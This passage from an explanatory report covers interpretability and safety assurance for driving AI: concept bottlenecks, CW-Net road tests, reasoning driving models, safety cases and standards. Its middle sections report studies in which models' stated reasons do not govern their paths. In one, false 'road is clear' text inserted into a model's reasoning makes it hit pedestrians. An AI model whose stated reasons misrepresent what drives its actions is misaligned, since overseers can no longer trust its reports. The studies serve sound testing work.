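Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the right response has an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. Knowing the true label removes 1 bit, while knowing the score removes all 1.5, so the score leaks half a bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

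Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model perform worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives pairs of models with similar accuracy but different leakage. Developers therefore have to test for leakage separately. One test trains two simple classifiers to predict the decision, one from the true concept labels and the other from the model's scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information that the labels don't.

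*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the scene or the decision, so a model that still decides well must be leaking information through concepts whose names are meaningless. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. An earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer uses graded concept activations.

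A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts to reach its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in several designs as how much more their concept scores revealed about the answer than the true concept labels did. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so it can do so without extra information in its concept scores.

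Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the leak in the table, but the car would then brake equally hard on wet and dry roads until someone added the concept "wet road". A strict bottleneck therefore needs a list of everything that matters for driving, and nobody has one. For example, a cyclist who glances over a shoulder may be about to turn, and a network might use that glance even if no engineer had thought to name it. The loss of such cues is the best argument for allowing leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that confining the decision to the named concepts can make a model substantially worse at its task. Rounding also doesn't rule out leakage completely. If *λ* is small, training could produce a network that reports "animal ahead" on wet roads because the false report improves the braking.

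### Deciding by likeness to stored examples

A *prototype network* replaces the named concepts with stored examples. Its first part turns the current scene into a list of numbers and measures the distance *d* from that list to the list for each stored example, or prototype. A common formula converts distance into likeness:

likeness = ln [ (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*) ]

The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. When *ε* is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a likeness of 4.6, a distance of 1 gives 0.7 and a distance of 3 gives 0.1, so only close matches have a high likeness. The final layer multiplies each likeness by a weight and adds up the results.

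Eoin Kenny, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah of MIT applied this idea in 2023 to networks that already control a machine. In their Prototype-Wrapper Network, people choose the examples, such as a typical left turn. The explanation for a movement is then a recorded scene that anyone can look at, together with its weight in the decision.

People can see that the network treats two scenes as alike, but not which features they share. If a car brakes because the street resembles a recording of a cyclist in a green cycle lane under a low sun, the match may be based on the cyclist, the paint or the light. The network compares scenes by the distance between their learned features, and two scenes that look alike to a person can be far apart by that measure. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise and compression artefacts too faint for people to notice could change which images a prototype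 network treated as similar.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Kenny and Shah then built a version with named concepts and put it in a real car, working with the robotaxi company Motional. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes this Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

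The starting point is a trained planner, which in simplified form has two steps:

*z* = *f*(*x*)

trajectory = *h*(*z*)

The many layers in *f* summarise the scene *x* as a list of unnamed numbers, *z*. The last part, *h*, turns these into a path. CW-Net keeps *f* exactly as it is, with its weights frozen, adds a concept classifier *g* and replaces *h* with a new final layer, *h*′:

*c* = *g*(*z*)

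trajectory = *h*′(*c*)

Training adjusts only the new parts. The classifier learns from scenes labelled with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the final layer learns to reproduce the original planner's decisions. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the published version used 130 million labelled examples.

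The new final layer receives *c* and nothing else. Suppose, with made-up weights, that it stops the car whenever this sum is above zero:

2 × "stopped vehicle" + 1.5 × "close to cyclist" − 1

With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.95 and the car stops. If an engineer sets "stopped vehicle" to 0, the sum is −0.85 and the car drives on. The scene affects the path only through the scores, so the engineer knows that the stopped-vehicle score was necessary for the planner to stop the car.

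Even with this narrow passage, CW-Net's driving scores in the preprint were within 1% of the original planner's. Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, gives the same figure for the published version in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026). The original planner was an earlier experimental one that Tomov says performed competitively but had notable gaps.

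### Three tests on the road

The researchers drove the car on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety driver who could watch the concepts on a display.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver concluded that the cone was the problem. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though the road ahead was clear. Tomov calls this a hallucination that stemmed from the planner's training data. Any engineer could have ruled out the cone without CW-Net by removing it. But the display suggested the next hypothesis, that the car was reacting to a vehicle that wasn't there, which could otherwise have taken many more removals to find.

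In another test, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but the concepts indicated that it hadn't. According to MIT News, the planner was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. Tomov says other parts of the car did detect the cyclist. An emergency braking system, separate from the planner, stopped the car when it got too close. After seeing the display, the safety driver was more careful around the cyclist, and follow-up analysis confirmed that the caution was justified.

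The cyclist test is the most valuable of the three. A planner that yields to cyclists looks the same from outside as one that ignores them and relies on a backup to prevent a crash. The difference matters when the backup fails or brakes too late. Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". That holds for the planner, but this test is a counterexample for the car as a whole.

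The preprint also reports a test with parked cars, which used a parallel version of the network. In that version, the original final part *h* still determines the path, while the concept classifier reads *z* separately. The concepts have no influence on the path, so the display is a post-hoc explanation. The test can show that the display was useful to a driver, but it isn't evidence that the concepts caused the driving.

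Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people rated their agreement with a mistaken belief about why the car behaved as it did. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. MIT News reports that the explanations also significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do in the published version's simulation studies, which used real driving situations from Las Vegas. People revise their beliefs when they see the concepts, and presumably would even if the concepts were wrong, so the benefit depends on how often the display is right.

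### How far the concepts explain the driving

In the preprint, the classifier detected concepts with a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are true. For a concept that applies in 100 of 10,000 scenes, these figures would mean 77 correct reports, 23 misses and about 258 false reports. Most of the reports are false mainly because the concept is rare, as in triage for rare failures. The published version used a much larger dataset, which may have changed these numbers.

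MIT News quotes Kenny as calling CW-Net "causally faithful", which is true of its scores. When the concept version drives, the scores in *c* determine the planner's path. Heat maps offer no such guarantee, but this one does not cover the names attached to the scores. If the score called "close to cyclist" rises beside a litter bin and causes the car to brake, the sentence "the car braked because it was close to a cyclist" is still false.

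The guarantee also applies only to the wrapped planner. CW-Net imitates the original planner's decisions, but the two can still differ in a particular scene, and the concept that made the wrapped planner stop may not be the reason the original would have stopped. A company that wants the guarantee has to use the wrapped planner for the driving itself.

CW-Net can't show why a concept was activated. At the place where the cone had stood, something in the scene raised the score for a stopped vehicle. It may have been a shadow, a kerb or a resemblance to a street in the training data. That score is computed by *f* and *g*, which are as unreadable as before. A shortcut can also arise in the concept classifier instead of the planner. If cyclists in the training data mostly ride on green paint, the classifier may learn to output "close to cyclist" when it detects the paint. The planner will then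 brake for an empty cycle lane while the display shows a plausible reason. To detect this shortcut, an engineer still has to erase the cyclist and repaint the lane in the input.

The closeness of the driving scores also raises a suspicion of leakage, because it is surprising that a planner can copy another to within 1% from concept reports that are false more than three-quarters of the time. This may be because the final layer can learn to give little weight to a concept that the classifier reports too often, and most driving requires only a few coarse distinctions. But the concept scores might also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Retraining the network on shuffled concept labels would help decide between these explanations.

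### Models that state their reasons in words

Sentences can describe almost anything, unlike a list of concepts fixed in advance. In September 2023, Wayve, a self-driving company in London, presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving videos and answered questions about them. LINGO-1 didn't control the car, so the reasons it gave for a movement could be sensible but unrelated to what had caused the movement. LINGO-2 followed in 2024 and output both commentary and a path to drive.

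Several driving models from 2025 and 2026 write out their reasoning before choosing a path. They are vision-language-action models, like the robot models that take instructions, and the best-studied ones belong to NVIDIA's Alpamayo family. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first reasoning version, which takes in camera images and the car's recent movement. The model writes a short explanation, such as that it is slowing for a pedestrian entering the crosswalk, and then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA reports that it has up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path.

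In the notation used for concept bottlenecks, with *r* for the written reasoning, the path is

trajectory = *h*(*x*, *r*)

The part of the model that generates the path receives the camera information as well as the sentence. Nothing in the design forces it to use the sentence, so it could in principle generate the path from the camera information alone.

Training doesn't guarantee the connection either. To teach the model to reason, NVIDIA labelled 700,000 segments of recorded driving with explanations. Human labellers listed possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, watched the next six seconds to see what the driver had decided, and then wrote a sentence linking the two. A large language model such as GPT-5 labelled most of the segments in a similar way, and people verified roughly 10%. Taking causes only from the earlier seconds prevents explanations based on events the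 driver couldn't have known about. But nobody asked the drivers why they had acted, so the model learned to write reasons that an observer would find good.

NVIDIA then added a reward for consistency between the model's stated decision and its path. A set of rules converts the path into basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the decision. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This raised consistency by 37%, according to the paper. Such agreement is useful, but the decision and the path can match without one guiding the other, because both depend on the same images.

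NVIDIA opened a larger model in the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026, TMTPost reported in *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addressed how to fit such models into a car's own computers. The independent tests below used the earlier Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, so newer models may behave differently.

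### Changing the words

The most direct way to test whether the movement depends on the reasoning is to replace only the reasoning. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber in *VLADriveBench*, using the driving simulator CARLA to test the two Alpamayo models and ORION, a model from other developers. They first checked the procedure by using it to feed each model its own unchanged text. The path stayed exactly the same, so the procedure itself had no effect.

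On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path. These changes added up as the model kept driving, and after 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its reasoning mentioned non-existent speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it completed the route every time.

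ORION also responded to new text, but not to what the text meant. When the researchers inserted reasoning that had accompanied braking into every step of another run, ORION's planned path became 0.44 metres shorter on average. With the same words in random order, it became 0.43 metres shorter. A string that only repeated the word "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's reasoning on that route, shortened the path by 0.85 metres. An engineer who read ORION's reasoning to find out why it had braked would learn nothing reliable. The reasoning was also poor as a description, since 14% of the 126 outputs the researchers inspected by hand contradicted themselves.

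Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested models on recordings of real driving in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the models' reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or rewrote the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any new wording might affect a model slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. The table shows how far the planned path moved on average, in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

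| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when proper text was missing than when its meaning was reversed. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rephrasing the original sentence. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning. Rewriting its decision moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

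Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had almost no effect, although rewriting it had a large one. This is probably because the images usually contain the same information as the reasoning, so the model can do without one of them. Similarly, losing either the radar or the camera changes nothing in the OR machine, but a false signal from either would make it brake. A deletion test alone would have suggested that Alpamayo 1.5 does not use its reasoning.

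Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues find a weak link between its reasoning and its actions. Part of the difference comes from the images. The Alpamayo models were trained on real streets, so CARLA's artificial streets probably reduce the influence of the images and increase that of the words. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits. Blanking the cameras is also a demanding comparison, because it removes the whole road, while a sentence concerns only one decision. The studies agree that the words have some effect on Alpamayo 1.5 and that their meaning has little or none on ORION.

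### When a wrong reason causes a crash

A network that acts on its stated reasons will also act on wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator and replaced its reasoning with the statement that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car had always stopped without the false text. With the text added, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The text seems to override the visual evidence when that evidence is weak, as with a pedestrian at the edge of the image, where a mistake is especially dangerous.

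Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. An error in the words can cause a crash if they control the car, but words that don't control the car can't explain what it does. Concept bottlenecks involve the same trade-off, since CW-Net's false report of a stopped vehicle would stop a car on an open road. Errors are easier to guard against in a concept bottleneck, because a developer can measure how often each of its few dozen concepts is wrong, while nobody can list all the false sentences that a language model might write.

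### Do the words match the scene and the movement?

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) found that a third of the reasoning it examined from Alpamayo 1.5 was unreliable. The study covered 150 pairs of reasoning and path that the model had produced in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Reasoning counted as reliable if it was true of the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. In 43 of the 50 failures, the text described something that the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasoning about lane changes was reliable in 16 of 42 cases, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping to a lane.

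In 74 of the 100 reliable cases, the path matched the stated manoeuvre. So the model gave a sound reason and acted on it in about half of the 150 pairs. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving may well be higher. One person judged most of the reasoning alone, although a second agreed on 9 of the 10 cases that both assessed after a joint practice round.

A mismatch can serve as a warning even if nobody knows which of the two outputs is wrong. Of the 26 paths that didn't match reliable reasoning, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Yu and colleagues built monitors that look for mismatches automatically. The best one, which also receives lane positions, caught most of the unsafe mismatches but raised many false alarms.

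Manalu and colleagues took real-world scenes in which a model had stated that it would move left or right, and checked on which side its path ended. Alpamayo 1.5 ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, slightly below chance. Some of the mismatches may not be real contradictions, because on a road that bends to the right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it was first pointing. Yu and colleagues used the lanes as their reference and found much better agreement, but they included all kinds of manoeuvre and only cases where the reasoning was reliable.

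AutoVLA did far better in the same comparison, moving to the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings, but rewriting its decision barely changed its path. Its words and movements agree because both follow from the images, so an engineer who checked only for agreement would wrongly conclude that it acts on its reasons. ORION was misleading in the same way in the simulator, where its stated intentions to speed up or slow down usually matched its movements.

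The stated reasons do at least change with the scene. Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models by erasing the object given as the reason from the video, along with its shadow and reflections, and running the model again. The object no longer appeared in the new reasoning. In some cases, however, the path stayed nearly the same or didn't match the manoeuvre described in the new reasoning.

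*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know which objects matter, which is different from responding to them. Models must distinguish objects that are affecting the car now, such as a green light, from those that could affect it within half a second, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and those that are merely visible, such as a parked van. The researchers put 7,285 questions of this kind to ten driving models and three general ones. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered well were no better at planning a suitable path when the researchers changed the scene in the question, for example by stating that the light had been red. Many either overreacted or kept the path they had planned for the original scene.

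### What each design guarantees

An engineer who wants to know why a car braked beside a cyclist can be sure of different things under each design.

| Design | What is certain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | Only the reported concepts reached the decision | Whether the reports were true, and what caused them |
| Concept bottleneck with graded scores | Only the scores reached the decision | The same, and what else the scores carried |
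| Prototype network | Only likeness to the stored examples counted | In what respect the scenes were alike |
| Concepts read in parallel | What the concept classifier reported | Whether the planner used any of it |
| Reasoning in words before the path | The model wrote this reason before it chose the path | Whether the path depended on it, and whether it was true |

The guarantees for concept bottlenecks and prototype networks come from the network's architecture, so they hold for every decision. The evidence for reasoning in words comes from experiments on particular models in particular scenes, and a company would have to repeat those experiments after each round of training. But reasoning in words can cover situations nobody listed in advance, such as a fire engine coming from behind or a worker waving traffic through. A bottleneck without concepts for these situations would have to brake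 or drive on for some other reason, and the concept named on the display would be wrong.

Developers could combine the two by translating each sentence into one of a fixed set of decisions and giving the path generator only that decision. The driving would probably get worse, as it does with any short list of concepts, because "nudge left" doesn't specify how far or how fast. Those details have to come from the images, and once the path generator receives the images, the path it produces no longer has to depend on the words.

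With any of these designs, a crash investigator still needs a log of which component issued the command. In the cyclist test, the planner had chosen to keep going, so even a perfect account of its reasons could not have explained the stop.

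## What can readable components contribute to a safety case?

Before a driverless machine goes into service, its maker has to show that it is safe enough. Many industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three building blocks. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings". *Evidence* is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An *argument* is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a large claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

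### From a requirement to a line of code

Suppose a car must brake when it is less than two seconds from hitting an obstacle. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line of code that implements this requirement, *d* / *v* < 2, and to tests with obstacles 1.9 and 2.1 seconds away. A reviewer can check that the requirement has code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it implements. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, requires this two-way record, known as *traceability*. For the most dangerous functions, it also highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

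A trained network breaks this chain at the code. The program that runs the network only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and running it on one photograph of an empty road can execute nearly every line. The usual measures of test coverage would then be high even if no test had included a pedestrian. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no single weight can be traced to the requirement about pedestrians.

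Developers have a set of examples instead of a detailed specification. In 2020, Simon Burton and colleagues called the underlying problem the *semantic gap*, the difference between what people want a system to do and what anyone has managed to specify.

A readable component can support part of a safety case. In a planner with a concept bottleneck, an engineer can trace "brake if a pedestrian is crossing" to a named concept and to the weight that the final layer gives it. The engineer still has to show, by testing on images, that the concept's score rises when a pedestrian is there. Those tests also measure the concept's error rate, which a reviewer can challenge.

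### A safety case for one crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets out requirements for a detector in a car that must stop for people at crossings. The example covers British roads in daylight and varying weather, and assumes that pedestrians cross only at crossings. The Tempe crash falls outside these conditions because it happened at night and away from a crosswalk. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify everyone on or close to the crossing. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.

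The main claim of a small safety case could be that, in this operating domain, the detector finds pedestrians early and accurately enough for the car to stop. It would need at least these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Could an explanation be evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The three requirements are strict enough | Braking calculations, track tests | No, because the claim is about the car and the road |
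| The data covers the operating domain | Counts of images by weather, distance, type of crossing and type of pedestrian | Only against the claim, by revealing a gap |
| The detector meets the requirements on images its developers have never used | Miss rates and position errors in each condition | No, because a miss counts whatever caused it |
| It still meets them in rain or glare, or with a scratched lens | Tests in those conditions, altered images, proofs for small changes | Yes, if it comes from changing the image and measuring the output |
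| It works inside the car, which reverts to a safe mode outside the operating domain | Tests of the whole car, logs, monitoring | Yes, for named outputs that control the car |

Anyone can check the first sub-claim. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that the car travels at 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and they conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop. Steady braking at that rate would take three seconds but only 25 metres, because the average speed is half the initial speed. The requirement therefore leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for the car to react. Their arithmetic is wrong, but the error adds a margin, and it was easy to find because they wrote down their reasoning.

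Gauerhof and colleagues found that the second sub-claim failed and the third remained unsettled, and they did not need an explanation of the network to do so. They trained a detector on the JAAD street videos and compared the data with their requirements. The videos showed no British crossings, no fog, no running pedestrians and nobody with an umbrella, and most of the people in them were much closer than 50 metres. The detector's miss rate, averaged over several levels of false alarm, was 46.78% for unobstructed pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall and 7.96% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. These averages are not directly comparable with the limit of one missed frame in five, which the team could not yet test, but they show that the detector was weakest on small, probably distant figures.

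An explanation could have helped with the second sub-claim. If the average heat map for pedestrians were bright on the crossing's stripes, the developers would have a reason to collect images of people without stripes and of stripes without people. The heat map couldn't support the fourth sub-claim, because attributions can misrepresent what a network relies on, but the result of erasing the stripes and running the detector again could support it.

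Explanations are generally better at undermining a sub-claim than at supporting one. In the cyclist test, CW-Net's display gave the safety driver a reason to doubt that the planner had stopped for the cyclist. But a thousand heat maps centred on pedestrians wouldn't show that the detector will find the next pedestrian.

A full safety case is much longer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* aims to provide a complete one for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system.

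### From failures per hour to a detector's score

Even a detector that meets its requirements may not make the car safe enough. *The Missing Link* points out that safety cases for automated driving set requirements for the whole system, while proposals for learned components set them for the component, without an argument connecting the two.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, constructed such a connection for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway:

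1. The car must leave its safe area with a probability of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about once in 100 million hours.
2. The car's estimate of its sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row.
3. The lane detector must be right in at least 88.9% of frames.
4. Its recall must be above 91.0% and its precision above 99.5%.

The critical step is from the second requirement to the third. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the probability of 143 consecutive errors to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors in different frames were independent, a detector that was wrong 86% of the time would pass, because 0.86¹⁴³ is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. But worn paint that misleads the detector in one frame will probably still be in view in the next. They therefore assume that the error rate grows by 5% from frame to frame, and they arrive at a limit of 2.7% for the initial rate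 *p*. The same limit comes from multiplying the error rates of all 143 frames:

*p*¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

At that limit, however, the single-frame rate exceeds 100% after about 75 frames, which is impossible for a probability. Shahbeigi and colleagues also relax the accuracy requirement from 97.3% to 88.9%, citing validation results and other safeguards in the car, while the limits on recall and precision still use the 2.7%. The scores at the end of the chain therefore depend heavily on an assumed growth rate and on engineering judgement. The chain still improves on a bare accuracy target, because a critic can see which step to challenge.

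An average failure rate doesn't account for a failure that recurs whenever a particular input appears. Shahbeigi and colleagues say developers must eliminate such failures before release. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the same figure, about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, as the target for safety-critical systems and concludes that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it.

### What standards and guidance require

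ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers machines that are dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian falls under ISO 21448, since the consultants found no failure of its hardware or software. Under this standard, developers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or a person lying on the road, that expose a weakness in the design. They try to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and to discover unknown ones.

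Readable code can help with that search. The software in Volvo's mining trucks checked for impassable ground only below a certain speed, and a reviewer could in principle have found that condition before a truck reached the ramp.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It adds the case where a trained model's output is not good enough. It also guides developers from safety requirements through data, training and testing to an assurance argument, which they must keep valid while the vehicle is in service.

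UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case but sets no fixed road test or pass mark. Developers must address a long list of hazards and topics or justify leaving them out. After launch, they must track measurements that would reveal a false assumption.

The University of York's method for learned components, AMLAS, is more of a working procedure. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out its six stages, with a detector for stop signs as the example:

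1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and its share of the system's safety requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
2. Translate these into requirements for a model, covering both its performance and its robustness to conditions such as rain, fog and glare.
3. Set requirements for the data and check the data against them. In the example, the images come from Germany, so staff must remove signs that don't exist in Britain.
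4. Train candidate models and keep a log of the reasons for each design decision.
5. Test the chosen model on difficult data that its developers have not used, and add formal proofs where possible.
6. Show that the requirements still hold once the model is part of the machine.

At each stage, the team fills in a prepared pattern of claims and evidence. Whether each number is acceptable depends on its context. The requirement in the example allows a false stop-sign detection in just under 1% of frames, which at 30 frames a second could mean one every three or four seconds. That rate is tolerable only if the next component ignores isolated detections.

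AMLAS lets a reviewer trace the team's decisions, such as why they chose a network or added synthetic rain, but it can't show which weights detect a sign.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations for developers, authorities and investigators from those that a pilot or other user needs during operation. The applicant must establish who needs an explanation of which output, and the explanation must be understandable, relevant and timely. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it doesn't settle what a fully autonomous drone would need.

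None of these documents bans black-box models. A maker may use one if the rest of the argument is strong enough.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, start from the people who ask for explanations. The table condenses their scheme.

| Person | When | What they need explained | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before approval | The data and the model as a whole | Confidence and compliance |
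| Company providing the service | Before deployment | The data and the model as a whole | Confidence and compliance |
| Accident investigator | After an incident | The particular output, the data and the model | Clarity and improvement |
| User, such as a driver | As the decision is made | The particular output | Consent, control or a challenge |
| Expert user, such as a doctor | As the decision is made | The particular output and the model | Deciding whether to act on it |
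| Person affected by a decision | As it is made, or later in court | The particular output | A challenge |

A single explanation is therefore unlikely to serve everyone. The concept display in a test car suits a safety driver, while a regulator deciding on approval needs to know how often each concept is wrong across the operating domain. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers of autonomous vehicles would find explanations during a journey very useful in practice. They would accept a more powerful black-box model if investigators could still analyse it after an incident.

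McDermid and colleagues give a medical example in which accuracy alone was not enough to choose between two models. The models were neural networks that advised on patients on ventilators, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. According to an attribution method, the slightly more accurate one gave more weight to age and gender, while the other relied more on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of a patient's breaths. They present this as a reason for regulators to ask further questions, and warn that a model can be biased even if it ignores gender. Because attributions can be unreliable, the scores justify little more than asking those questions.

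McDermid and colleagues also distinguish explanation from justification. An explanation method may indicate that a network gave great weight to one feature, but people chose the training data and decided what level of error was acceptable. The model's makers still have to justify those choices in the safety case, even if the model is perfectly readable.

### The same evidence in simulation and on the road

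Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from simulation, because nobody can safely stage thousands of near misses at foggy crossings. The results carry over to real streets only if the detector treats simulated and real images alike. Identical outputs don't prove that it does, because a steering network could output the same angle for both images while relying on the lane markings in the real one and a pattern in the sky in the simulated one.

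Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, proposed a check for this. They take a real image and search for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map, *M*, of the evidence that the output seems to depend on. After doing the same for the simulated version of the scene, they reduce both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and average the squared differences:

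*D* = (1/256) Σ (*M*ᵣₑₐₗ − *M*ₛᵢₘ)²

A large *D* suggests that the network used different evidence in the two images.

They tested the method on 96 real scenes, each recreated by ten image generators, with three networks that estimate the steering angle, the drivable area or the lane lines. That makes 2,880 comparisons. In 426 of them, or 14.8%, the simulated image ranked well for its appearance and the network's output but badly for the evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, 13.5% would do so by chance. A realistic image with the right output therefore indicated almost nothing about whether the evidence had stayed the same. The rankings only compare the images with one another, so they do not show how many of the 426 cases were dangerous failures.

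Safaei and colleagues also checked whether the method could find a shortcut they had planted. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. On 60 test frames, both copies matched the original network's output equally well. The first copy's map was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and it differed from the original network's map about twice as much as the second copy's map did.

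The weak point is that the map is itself a post-hoc explanation. When Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison with plain gradients, the two methods' results matched closely for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For the steering and lane-line networks, whether an image counts as a mismatch therefore depends largely on the method. They also trained generators to preserve the evidence, but found no significant improvement.

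They rightly say that a large difference can be a reason to reject simulated evidence or examine it by hand, but a small one doesn't show that the network is safe. The screening is fast enough to run routinely, since all 96 scenes take about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

### What can be proved about a tree and a network

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a stated range. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between systems built on explicit rules and symbols, which are often easier to verify, and learned systems, which usually scale better to complex tasks.

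A hypothetical decision tree for following another car has five leaves:

1. If the gap is under 15 metres and shrinking, brake.
2. If it is under 15 metres and not shrinking, hold the speed.
3. If it is 15 to 40 metres and shrinking by more than 5 metres a second, brake.
4. If it is 15 to 40 metres and not shrinking that fast, hold the speed.
5. If it is over 40 metres, accelerate.

To prove that the car never accelerates with a gap under 20 metres, a checker looks at the first four leaves, the only ones that can apply there. None of them accelerates, so the statement is true for every possible gap and speed. The same procedure finds faults. The tree should always brake when a collision is less than two seconds away, but when the gap is 41 metres and shrinking by 25 metres a second, the car accelerates even though a collision is 1.6 seconds away.

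A computer could check a tree with 1,024 leaves in the same way, so the proof depends more on a simple structure and named inputs than on the model being short enough to read.

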